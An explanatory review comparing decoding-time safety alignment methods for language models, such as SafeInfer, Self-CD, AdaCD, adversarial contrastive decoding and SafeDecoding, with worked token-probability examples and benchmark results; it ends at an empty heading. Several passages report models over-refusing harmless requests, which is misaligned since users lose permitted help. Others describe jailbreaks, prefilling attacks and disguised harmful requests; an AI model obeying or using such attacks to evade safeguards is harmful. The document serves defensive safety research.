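# Decoding-time safety alignment of language models: contextual and multi-objective methods compared

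## What is decoding-time safety alignment?

Decoding-time safety alignment is a family of methods that make a language model's replies safer while the model is generating them. The methods change the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text, but not the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). Developers more often align a model (bring its behaviour into line with what people want) by training it further. Decoding-time methods work after training, on a frozen model called the base model, which may have had extensive safety training or none.

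Safety in this literature mostly means not helping with harmful requests, such as those for instructions on fraud or weapons. This includes harmful requests made through jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model give a reply it would normally refuse. A method also has to keep the model useful for harmless requests, because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

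### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it turns the prompt and the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A final layer converts the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses h for the hidden state, W and b for the final layer's parameters, and Wh + b for the logits. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The model uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

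In a simplified example, a base model receives a request that may be harmful and can begin its reply with only three tokens. It gives "Sure" a logit of 0.88, "Sorry" a logit of 0 and "It" a logit of −0.51. The exponentials are about 2.4, 1 and 0.6, which add up to 4, so the probabilities are 0.60 for "Sure", 0.25 for "Sorry" and 0.15 for "It". These numbers are invented, but *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on harmful answers as more likely to open with "Sure" than with "Sorry". The first token can affect the whole response because the model conditions every later token on it.

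A decoding rule then chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy search takes the most probable token, so it picks "Sure" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "Sorry" one time in four. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the usual refinements in *Beyond Tokens*. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens; with k = 2, "It" drops out and the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.71. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, and temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. None of these rules takes into account whether the resulting text is safe.

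### What can change while the weights stay fixed

The earliest place to intervene is the hidden state h. Entesari and colleagues add a steering vector u to it, which changes the next-token probabilities to softmax(W(h + u) + b) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A decoder can instead adjust the logits or probabilities directly. For example, if "Sorry" has a probability of 0.25, adding 1 to its logit multiplies its unnormalised probability by e, about 2.72, and its probability after renormalising is 0.48.

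The other option is to let the model propose several continuations and choose among them. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) keeps the most probable next tokens, extends each by a fixed number of tokens, scores the extensions, and adds that score to the model's log-probability. Best-of-N is the extreme case, in which the model writes N complete replies and a scorer keeps the best one.

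Authors disagree on how much of this counts as decoding. Wang and colleagues use the word only for procedures that work on the model's output distribution, and class prompting and changes to hidden states separately. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) also applies "decoding-time alignment" to methods that inject safety guidance into the model's internal representations. The wider usage makes more sense for a comparison of safety methods, because both kinds of method change a frozen model's output during generation.

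A filter that only blocks finished replies is not decoding-time safety alignment, even in the wider sense of the term. Developers often place a guard model, a separate classifier of safe and unsafe text, between the user and the main model. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) treats such classifiers as a different line of work from activation steering and decoding-time interventions. The reason is that blocking a reply does not determine what the model should say instead, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. A guard model can still be part of a decoding-time method if its classification of a partial reply changes which tokens come next. Best-of-N also counts, although it scores only finished replies, because the scores determine which reply the user gets.

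### Why not retrain?

The usual reason given for aligning a model at decoding time is that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, is expensive. Einbinder and colleagues point out that developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes. Huang and colleagues call objectives "neither static nor universal", and add that a company may not want to give a confidential scoring model to whoever trains the language model.

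Even more models may be needed when users weigh several goals differently. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, observe that there are few goals, often under five, but unlimited ways to weight them. Three goals, with weights that sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, give 66 combinations. Training a model for each combination would take 66 training runs, compared with three if one model is trained per goal and their predictions are mixed at decoding time.

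Changing the weights can also undo safety that a model already has. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but explained it after training on 1,600 ordinary instruction examples. Training on maths word problems did not have that effect. In all 138 versions, a simple linear classifier fitted on the original model could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the hidden state at the end of the request. This shows that the hidden state carries the information, not that the model uses it, but it suggests that a method working from hidden states would still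 have a usable signal after careless fine-tuning.

Model editing, which rewrites a few weights to change a particular stored fact, affects safety less consistently. Banerjee edited Llama 2 and found that unsafe replies rose from 31.55% to 43.55% on one set of harmful questions and fell from 49.09% to 24.45% on another. So editing can weaken safety, but these figures do not show that it generally does.

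Steering at decoding time adds computation to every reply instead of to training, and Huang and colleagues concede that their method slows generation.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

Much of the field starts from one objective. Let r(x, y) be the reward for reply y to prompt x, usually the output of a reward model, which is a model trained on human or machine preferences to score replies. Write π₀ for the base model's distribution over replies and π for the new one. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise

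average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀: it is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect, and text that maximises their score without restraint tends to exploit their errors. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, among many others, give the solution:

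π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training-time method, trains the model toward the distribution this formula gives. Decoding-time methods often try to sample from the same distribution without fine-tuning the model.

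The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes this as picking a point on the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For example, suppose the first token is the whole reply, and "Sorry" has a reward of 1 while the other two tokens have 0.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "It" | KL from base |
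|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from the base model's probabilities. "Sure" stays four times as probable as "It" at every β because the two have the same reward. A token with zero probability under the base model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

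Papers differ in how they define the parameter that controls steering strength. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it, and Einbinder and colleagues do the same with λ, so in those papers a larger value means stronger steering.

### Why a reward for a reply does not score a token

The table simplifies by treating each reply as a single token. A real reply that starts with "Sure" could go on to give a recipe for a poison, or it could ask, "Sure, but is anyone in danger right now?" A safety score can distinguish the two finished replies, but not from their first token, which is the same in both.

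Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained only on complete replies may give any score to an incomplete one, so running it on unfinished text is not guaranteed to produce useful scores. In their example, the reward model gives zero to every unfinished reply and the full score at the last token. It ranks complete replies correctly, but a decoder that follows it gets no guidance until the final token, when guidance is of little use.

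The exact rule multiplies each candidate token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over every way the reply could continue, with each continuation weighted by its probability under the base model. Chittepu and colleagues call this sum intractable. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million possible continuations just two tokens long.

Practical methods therefore approximate the ideal distribution. Many estimate a value function, the expected final score of a reply given its unfinished beginning. For example, if safe replies score 1, unsafe replies score 0, and 30% of replies that open with "Sure" are safe, then "Sure" has a value of 0.3. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that an exact value function would make token-by-token sampling from the ideal distribution feasible. In practice the value function is never exact, and much of the difference between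 methods is in how they handle the error. Best-of-N avoids the problem by scoring only finished replies, but it has to generate N of them.

### Context signals and objective signals

A reward is only one possible source of steering. Some methods use a context signal, which is information from the prompt, the text so far, example replies or the model's internal state. SafeInfer, part of Banerjee's thesis, includes a step that shifts the model's hidden state with a vector computed from example refusals. Other methods use an objective signal, which comes from a model that scores text against a single goal, such as harmlessness, or is itself tuned for that goal. Multi-objective decoding, from Shi and colleagues, combines the predictions of several models tuned for different goals. Preference weights, which are non-negative and usually sum to one, set how much each goal counts.

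A context signal can be a poor guide when a request looks nothing like the examples the signal is based on. The quality of an objective signal is limited by the quality of the model that scores or represents the goal.

Many methods use both kinds of signal, so the distinction is better for classifying signals than methods. Huang and colleagues put an alignment instruction in the prompt and then choose among continuations by reward. Entesari and colleagues steer the hidden state in whatever direction raises a reward.

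### How researchers score the results

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that receive an unsafe reply, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers 200 harmful prompts with 150 refusals, 20 harmless evasions and 30 unsafe replies. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) counts the replies that a judge model calls unsafe, which gives 15%. *Minionese* (2026) counts every reply that its classifier does not label a refusal, which gives 25% for the same replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that some studies count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works. With a 15% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

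Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. If a model refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 8%. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) collects such prompts and attributes the problem largely to oversensitivity to particular words. For example, asking how to "blow up a balloon" can trigger a refusal. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of diffusion language models (which refine many tokens in parallel), refusal rates with two defences averaged under 1% on reasoning, maths and coding tasks. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points, from 12% without a defence.

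*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that models which seldom refuse safe prompts also tend to refuse fewer unsafe ones. Because of this trade-off, researchers often run a method at several settings and plot the results. For example, three settings might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, 0.6 for both, and 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. These settings form a Pareto frontier because moving from any one to another improves one score and worsens the other. A fourth setting that scored 0.5 for both would not be on the frontier, since the second setting has higher scores for both.

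Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. With two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a fixed reference point to each result, counting overlaps once. With more objectives, the area becomes a volume. Larger is better, and *UniARM* (2026) notes that both good results and a wide spread of them increase the measure. The choice of reference point can change which method ranks higher. From (0, 0), the three settings above cover 0.54, while a rival method with a single result at (0.7, 0.7) covers 0.49. From (0.2, 0.2), the three settings cover 0.22 and the rival covers 0.25.

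Hypervolume has no standard reference point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) places it a little below the worst score that any of the compared methods obtained on each objective, so adding one bad method can change every method's hypervolume. *APEX* (2026), which deals with image generation, uses the base model's scores in its main comparison. Hypervolume also depends on what each score includes. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) leaves refusals out of its safety score because a model could otherwise maximise that score by refusing everything. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even when the papers all call their objectives helpfulness and harmlessness.

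## How do context-adaptive methods use examples and contrasts to steer a reply?

Context-adaptive methods steer a model with material that shows it how to behave or how not to. SafeInfer (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds. Example refusals shift the base model's hidden state, and the decoder then subtracts the token scores of a deliberately harmful copy of the model. Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on two chat models, Llama-2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. They also tested each half separately, which gives some idea of how much each contributes.

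### Turning example refusals into a vector

SafeInfer's first phase starts from about 100 prompts. Each contains ten harmful questions with safe answers, such as "I do not answer this because it is harmful", and ends with an unanswered question. A model given such a prompt tends to continue the pattern and refuse. SafeInfer stores that tendency as a vector, so the examples do not have to be included in every user's prompt.

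To build the vector, Banerjee and colleagues record the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They average each head's output over the prompts and add the averages together. If SV is that sum and h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + γ × SV.

The number γ sets how strongly the vector steers the reply, and the experiments use 0.5. The method adds the vector at the ninth layer, roughly a third of the way through the network.

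The choice of heads follows earlier work that ranked them by how much they affected a model's answers across several tasks. This ranking is not specific to safety, which may be one reason the vector is weak on its own.

### Subtracting a harmful model

For the second phase, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the base model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The base model's weights stay fixed, so the method is still decoding-time alignment, but it requires some training and a second model in memory.

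At each step, both models give every token a probability. SafeInfer combines these into a union distribution, C, by taking the larger of the two probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to sum to one. Each token's score is then its probability under the base model after the first phase, minus λ times its probability in C. The experiments set λ to 0.99.

In the three-token example, suppose the vector changes nothing and the harmful model strongly prefers "Sure".

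| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Harmful model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Larger of the two | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Union distribution C | 0.692 | 0.192 | 0.115 |
| Base model − 0.99 × C | −0.085 | 0.060 | 0.036 |

"Sorry" now has the highest score, so greedy search picks it. Sampling would require converting the scores to probabilities first, because one is negative and they add up to 0.01.

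The union distribution keeps the other two tokens, "Sorry" and "It", at their original ratio of five to three. Only tokens with a higher probability under the harmful model than under the base model become less likely relative to the rest. Subtracting the harmful model's probabilities directly would be simpler, but "Sorry" would then score 0.230 and "It" 0.071, a ratio of more than three to one.

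If the two models agree exactly, C equals the base distribution and every score is 1% of the original probability (0.006, 0.0025 and 0.0015), so the ranking does not change. This is the right result for a harmless request, where harmful fine-tuning should make little difference. But if the base model already answers harmful requests as readily as the harmful copy, the subtraction will not steer it away from harmful replies.

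The formula cannot overturn a nearly certain choice either. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the harmful model gives it 1. "Sure" then scores 0.007, while a single alternative with the remaining 0.05 scores only 0.003. When the base model is less certain, a tiny difference between the two models' probabilities can be enough to change the choice. If the harmful model's probabilities in the table were 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14, "Sorry" would still score highest.

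### Which phase does the work?

The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests. AdvBench covers a wide range of harmful instructions, and TechHazardQA covers technical topics such as biotechnology and cybersecurity.

| | Llama-2, AdvBench | Llama-2, TechHazardQA | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.00% | 43.00% | 65.00% | 72.42% |
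| Vector alone | 14.62% | 45.57% | 54.23% | 70.42% |
| Contrast alone | 1.92% | 8.85% | 22.31% | 50.57% |
| SafeInfer (both) | 2.69% | 6.14% | 21.54% | 48.28% |

Most of the safety gain comes from the contrast with the harmful model. On AdvBench, Llama-2 was slightly safer with the contrast alone than with the full method, though the difference was only a handful of replies. On the other five test sets, adding the vector to the contrast lowered Llama-2's attack success rate by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

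The vector sometimes made the models less safe when used alone. Llama-2's rate on TechHazardQA rose by 2.57 points. Mistral's rose from 35.09% to 46.35% on HarmEval, a question set that Banerjee and colleagues wrote and used to build both phases.

The strongest evidence for combining the phases comes from harmful requests rewritten as programming tasks ("Write a function that performs..."). Llama-2 gave unsafe replies to 86.85% of these. The rate was 87.71% with the vector alone, 28.28% with the contrast alone, and 16.57% with both. One possible explanation is that the vector makes a harmful token less likely but still leaves it ranked first, and the contrast can then move another token ahead of it. The attack success rates cannot confirm this because they do not measure changes in token probabilities.

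The vector may also prevent some unnecessary refusals. When Banerjee and colleagues varied γ on Llama-2 with λ fixed at 0.99, values below 0.5 gave about the same attack success rate as 0.5 did, but more over-refusal. Values above 0.5 made both slightly or clearly worse. So a table of attack success rates would not show part of the vector's benefit.

SafeInfer was much less effective on Mistral, where more than a fifth of AdvBench requests and nearly half of TechHazardQA requests still received unsafe replies. Mistral was less safe to begin with, so its predictions may often have been too close to the harmful model's for the contrast to help. Adding the vector did help on one other test set, NicheHazardQA, where the rate of unsafe replies fell from 35.03% with the contrast alone to 27.04%. About three-quarters of that drop came from one category, fake news and propaganda.

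SafeInfer also protected Llama-2 against five automated jailbreak methods, which succeeded on 29% to 52% of AdvBench requests against the base model and on 0% to 7% against SafeInfer.

### Edited models and ordinary tasks

SafeInfer also reduced attack success on every test set after Banerjee and colleagues edited Llama-2 with the ROME algorithm. With SafeInfer, the edited model's attack success rate was zero on four of the six test sets, 3.16% on NicheHazardQA and 6.29% on TechHazardQA. On the requests disguised as programming tasks, the rate fell from 88.29% to 23.71%.

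Most of this reduction again comes from the contrast. Used alone, the contrast brought the edited model's rate below 2% on the same four test sets, while the vector alone raised the rate on all four. On HEx-PHI, a set of requests in prohibited categories, the vector alone raised the rate from 24.45% to 35.45%.

Ordinary abilities declined only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-2's score fell from 46.90% to 46.47% and Mistral's from 62.00% to 61.60%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-2 went from 22.29% to 22.07% and Mistral from 51.9% to 51.5%. GSM8K is the more informative test here because the model has to write out its working and has more opportunities to go wrong. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17.83% to 20.09% for Llama-2 and stayed at 5.22% for Mistral.

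*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* criticises SafeInfer and similar methods for adding computation, reducing usefulness and transferring poorly between models. The Mistral results support the criticism about transfer, but the benchmark scores give little support to the one about usefulness, at least for these two models. SafeInfer does add computation because it runs two models for every token. Banerjee and colleagues reduce the delay with speculative sampling, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and the full procedure checks them together.

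### Contrasting a model with itself

A decoder can also obtain a contrast by running the same model twice with different instructions, which avoids training a second model. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to reduce over-refusal. Its method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), compares the model's output with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that emphasises safety.

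The method came from a study of why models refuse harmless questions. Llama-2 and Vicuna gave the word "kill" similar weight whether the question was about killing a person or a Python process, and a safety prompt increased that weight. The prompt also made stock refusals of safe questions more likely. For Llama-2-7B, it lowered the refusals' perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, from 83.0 to 21.9.

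If y is the list of logits with the safety prompt and y′ the list without it, Self-CD chooses the next token from

softmax(y − α × (y − y′)).

The difference y − y′ is largest for the tokens that the safety prompt promotes, mostly the openings of refusals. Setting α to 1 cancels the prompt's effect and leaves y′. Shi and colleagues recommend 2.5, which makes refusals less likely than they would be without the prompt.

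Suppose a safety prompt raises the logit of "Sorry" from 0 to 1.5 and leaves "Sure" at 0.88 and "It" at −0.51. The probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.25 to 0.60. Self-CD then subtracts 2.5 times this increase in the logit, which lowers the logit to −2.25 and the probability to 0.03.

Across eight models, Self-CD reduced the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions from 37.2% with the safety prompt to 4.8%. Removing the prompt without applying Self-CD accounts for about half of that improvement. For Llama-2-7B, the rate was 54.4% with the prompt, 38.0% without it and 10.0% with Self-CD. The choice of α = 2.5 probably makes these results look slightly better than they should, because the comparison that favoured it used the same XSTest questions. At α = 3, Llama-2-7B's refusal rate rose again to 17.2%.

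Shi and colleagues compared pairs of replies from four models, with and without Self-CD, and reported almost no loss of safety. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found a clear loss when they tested Self-CD on three newer models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. On average, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 29.5% to 21.7%, but refusals of malicious prompts also fell, from 99.5% to 93.1%. The share of malicious prompts that the models did not refuse therefore rose from 0.5% to 6.9%. The later test is better evidence about safety because it counts refusals directly, whereas a reply can do nearly as well as another in a paired comparison and still contain information it should have withheld.

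Self-CD has the drawback of suppressing refusals whatever the user asks. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) instead makes safe replies more likely by contrasting the normal prompt with a reverse prompt, written to elicit bad behaviour, but this can also encourage refusals of harmless requests. In its tests on Alpaca-7B, a hand-written reverse prompt worked best in most cases. An empty reverse prompt worked worst but still sometimes beat ordinary decoding.

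AdaCD, a method by Qi and colleagues, compares two runs of the model to decide whether to strengthen or weaken refusal. One run is normal, and the other adds the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!". If both runs have the same most probable token, and the normal run gives it at least 90% of the probability that the other run does, the decoder strengthens refusal. Otherwise it weakens refusal. The reasoning is that a model with no special prompt already leans toward refusing a malicious request, so the two runs agree, whereas they tend to diverge on a harmless request.

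AdaCD reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 19.2% and kept refusals of malicious ones at 99.6%. When Qi and colleagues removed the switch and always strengthened refusal, the models refused 48.0% of harmless prompts. Always weakening refusal lowered that to 14.8%, but refusals of malicious prompts fell to 97.5%. AdaCD added only 2% to 5% to the time per token because it acts on just the first few tokens, while Self-CD roughly doubled it. However, the models refused nearly all malicious prompts before any intervention, so these results do not show how the switch behaves when a jailbreak has made the normal run compliant. In that case the two runs would disagree, and the rule would weaken refusal further.

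### Contrasting safe and harmful distributions

How well a contrast between two prompts works depends on how far apart they push the model. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore optimises both prompts instead of writing them by hand. Its method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), uses soft prompts, which are lists of numbers in the model's internal format, placed before the user's message. These numbers need not correspond to any words.

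The training set contains only 600 pairs. ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, and a Llama-2 model without safety training answered each under three different prompts. The optimisation adjusts a safeguarding prompt to make refusals of the unsafe instructions more likely and harmful answers less likely. It adjusts an adversarial prompt to do the opposite. Both prompts must also preserve normal answers to safe instructions. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the process takes a few minutes per model on a graphics processor.

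During generation, the model runs once with each prompt, and the final logits are

safeguarding logits − α × adversarial logits.

Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 0.88 and "Sorry" 0.50 with the safeguarding prompt, so the model would still comply. With the adversarial prompt, their logits are 2 and −1. Subtracting the adversarial logits, scaled by α = 0.5, lowers "Sure" to −0.12 and raises "Sorry" to 1, so the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5 because larger values begin to suppress good tokens.

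The ACD experiments covered seven models and five sets of 100 harmful requests. With an ordinary hand-written safety prompt, 71.4% of replies were harmless on average, and ACD raised this to 92.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison, which contrasts hand-written or empty prompts, reached 85.4%. Most of the gain came from models with little or no safety training. A version of Llama-2 without safety training went from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna-13B went from 92.2% to 97.2%. Two models with extensive safety training, Llama-2-chat and Llama-3-Instruct, already scored at least 98% on the three sets used to test them, so they had almost no room to improve.

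Subtraction alone worked less well here than in SafeInfer, where subtracting a harmful distribution from an otherwise unmodified model prevented most unsafe replies. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the adversarial logits from the Llama-2 version without safety training, and gave that model no safety prompt, only 18% of its AdvBench replies were harmless. The figure was 92% with the safeguarding prompt and an empty prompt as the contrast, and 96% with both optimised prompts. The difference from SafeInfer is probably due to the base model, since SafeInfer started from chat versions with some tendency to refuse. A model without safety training behaves much the same with or without an adversarial prompt, so subtracting the adversarial logits changes little unless another prompt makes the model more likely to refuse.

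ACD had mixed effects on ordinary instructions. On 100 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, two Llama versions did as well with ACD as without it, or slightly better, but Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. The main experiments do not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where a strong push toward refusal would be most likely to do damage.

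### Changing what the model reads

Two methods from 2026 change the model's input for each request and leave the decoding rule unchanged. The first, *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model a written warning. A guard model reads the user's prompt and assigns it a safety label and any risk categories. If the label is "unsafe", the system refuses at once. Otherwise, it puts a short risk report in front of the prompt and lets the main model answer. A slower version replaces the guard model with an agent that can run several checks before it writes the report. Neither version needs access to the main model's weights or logits, so both also work with models available only through an API.

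The results varied widely with the type of attack. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-Thinking on AdvBench requests hidden behind academic-style citations, and the attack success rate fell from 82% to 20% with the guard model and 7% with an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. For an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, the rate fell from 98% to 67% with the guard model and 1% with the agent. Attacks that unfold as a story over several turns were harder to stop, and their success rate fell from 100% to 69% with the guard model and 54% with the agent. These figures include requests that the system blocked outright, so they do not isolate how much the injected report changed the model's own replies.

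The second method, from *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, keeps the user's words and alters their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The model first writes a reply, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it from 0 to 1 on 13 types of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the method adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates new replies and has the service score those as well. With X for the original embeddings, U for a random change, μ for its size and Φ for the harm score, it averages

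(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ × U

over several random changes. The average points in the direction that increases harm, so the method moves the embeddings the opposite way and tries again, up to ten times. A constraint keeps them close to the originals, and in every case the altered embeddings still corresponded most closely to the user's original tokens.

On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the number of Llama 3.1-8B replies that the service flagged as harmful fell from 218 to 0. Flagged replies also fell to zero for three of the other four models tested, but 59 of 278 remained for Gemma 3, the smallest model. For prompts that needed it, the search took about 12 seconds per prompt for Llama and 28 for Qwen3-14B.

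The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the same moderation service guided the search and scored the result. The search stops when the score falls below 0.1 or the attempts run out, so success partly means that the method found replies that score well on this service, and a separate judge could disagree. The test on harmless prompts showed that harm scores did not rise, but an unnecessary refusal can also receive a low harm score.

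## When during a reply should the decoder step in?

SafeInfer and ACD steer every token of a reply, while AdaCD acts on only the first few. An early change can redirect the whole reply, but the decoder has little text to work from at that point. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) describes the same trade-off for answer correctness rather than safety. Altering early tokens changed the final text more often than altering later ones, but signs that an answer was going wrong were weaker early on.

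### Why the first tokens matter

Safety training changes the start of a reply much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. The Llama-2 chat model they tested opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. They also measured the KL divergence between chat models and their pre-trained versions, which had no safety training, on harmful answers to the same requests. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

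The opening words of a reply often determine whether the rest is safe. The pre-trained Llama-2 model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". In a prefilling attack, the attacker exploits this by writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's a detailed guide", which the model then continues. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more harmful tokens, the share of harmful replies from chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

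They suggest that this comes from how developers train models. Developers rarely write training examples in which a reply starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, training seldom penalises the model for continuing a harmful reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned.

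In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of safety training fades during a reply in Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pre-trained models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later.

### What steering every token costs

An obvious remedy is to steer the whole reply. Bach and colleagues did this by penalising every token to which the pre-trained model gave a higher probability than the safety-trained model did. The decoder subtracts

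α × (pre-trained logit − safety-trained logit)

from the token's original logit. This kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout the reply. In a prefilling attack with four supplied tokens, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and most other benchmark scores changed by about a point or less. These benchmarks mostly ask for a choice between options or a short answer, though, so they would not reveal damage to longer replies.

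In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that subtracting an uncensored model's logits from those of Qwen2.5-7B at every step severely damaged reply quality. At full strength, the subtraction cut the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%, but among replies that needed no intervention, the win rate against GPT-4o dropped from 64.5% to almost zero.

The formula is probably part of the reason. If both models give "Sure" a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of 0, subtracting one model's logits from the other's leaves zero for both tokens, which makes them equally likely. Bach and colleagues' penalty is zero when the models agree, so it leaves the original logits unchanged.

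### Steering only the opening

SafeDecoding, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), steers just the first two tokens. It relies on a jailbroken model still giving refusals some probability. When they attacked Vicuna, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "Sorry" and "I" were still among the top candidates.

To raise the probability of such tokens, they fine-tune a copy of the base model on its own refusals of 36 harmful questions. This copy is the safety expert. At each of the first two steps, the decoder works down both models' ranked lists until they have at least five tokens in common. It then gives each shared token x the score

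p(x) + α × (p′(x) − p(x)),

where p is the base model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. From the third token on, the base model continues normally.

Suppose the base model gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "It" probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the expert gives them 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. With an α of 3, the scores are −0.90, 2.05 and −0.15, so greedy search picks "Sorry". This α also magnifies small differences between the models. If the expert's probabilities were 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, both models would rank "Sure" first, but the scores would be 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, and the decoder would still pick "Sorry". This may be one reason later papers report over-refusal with SafeDecoding.

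Six jailbreak methods succeeded on 40% to 100% of attempts against Vicuna without SafeDecoding, and on 0% to 9% with it. For Llama-2, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 4%. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama-2.

A safe opening does not guarantee a safe reply. Xu and colleagues found that the model first refused and then agreed to help in 31 of 250 cases. Their attack success rates could miss such cases because any reply containing a stock refusal phrase was counted as safe. However, a separate rating by GPT-4 supports the main result. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's average harm score was no higher than 1.44 under any of the attacks, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

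SafeDecoding also depends heavily on its expert model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* tested it on Vicuna against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. The attack success rate was 0% with SafeDecoding's own expert, 46% with one trained on different safety data, and 92% with a much smaller model as the expert.

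### Borrowing an opening from another model family

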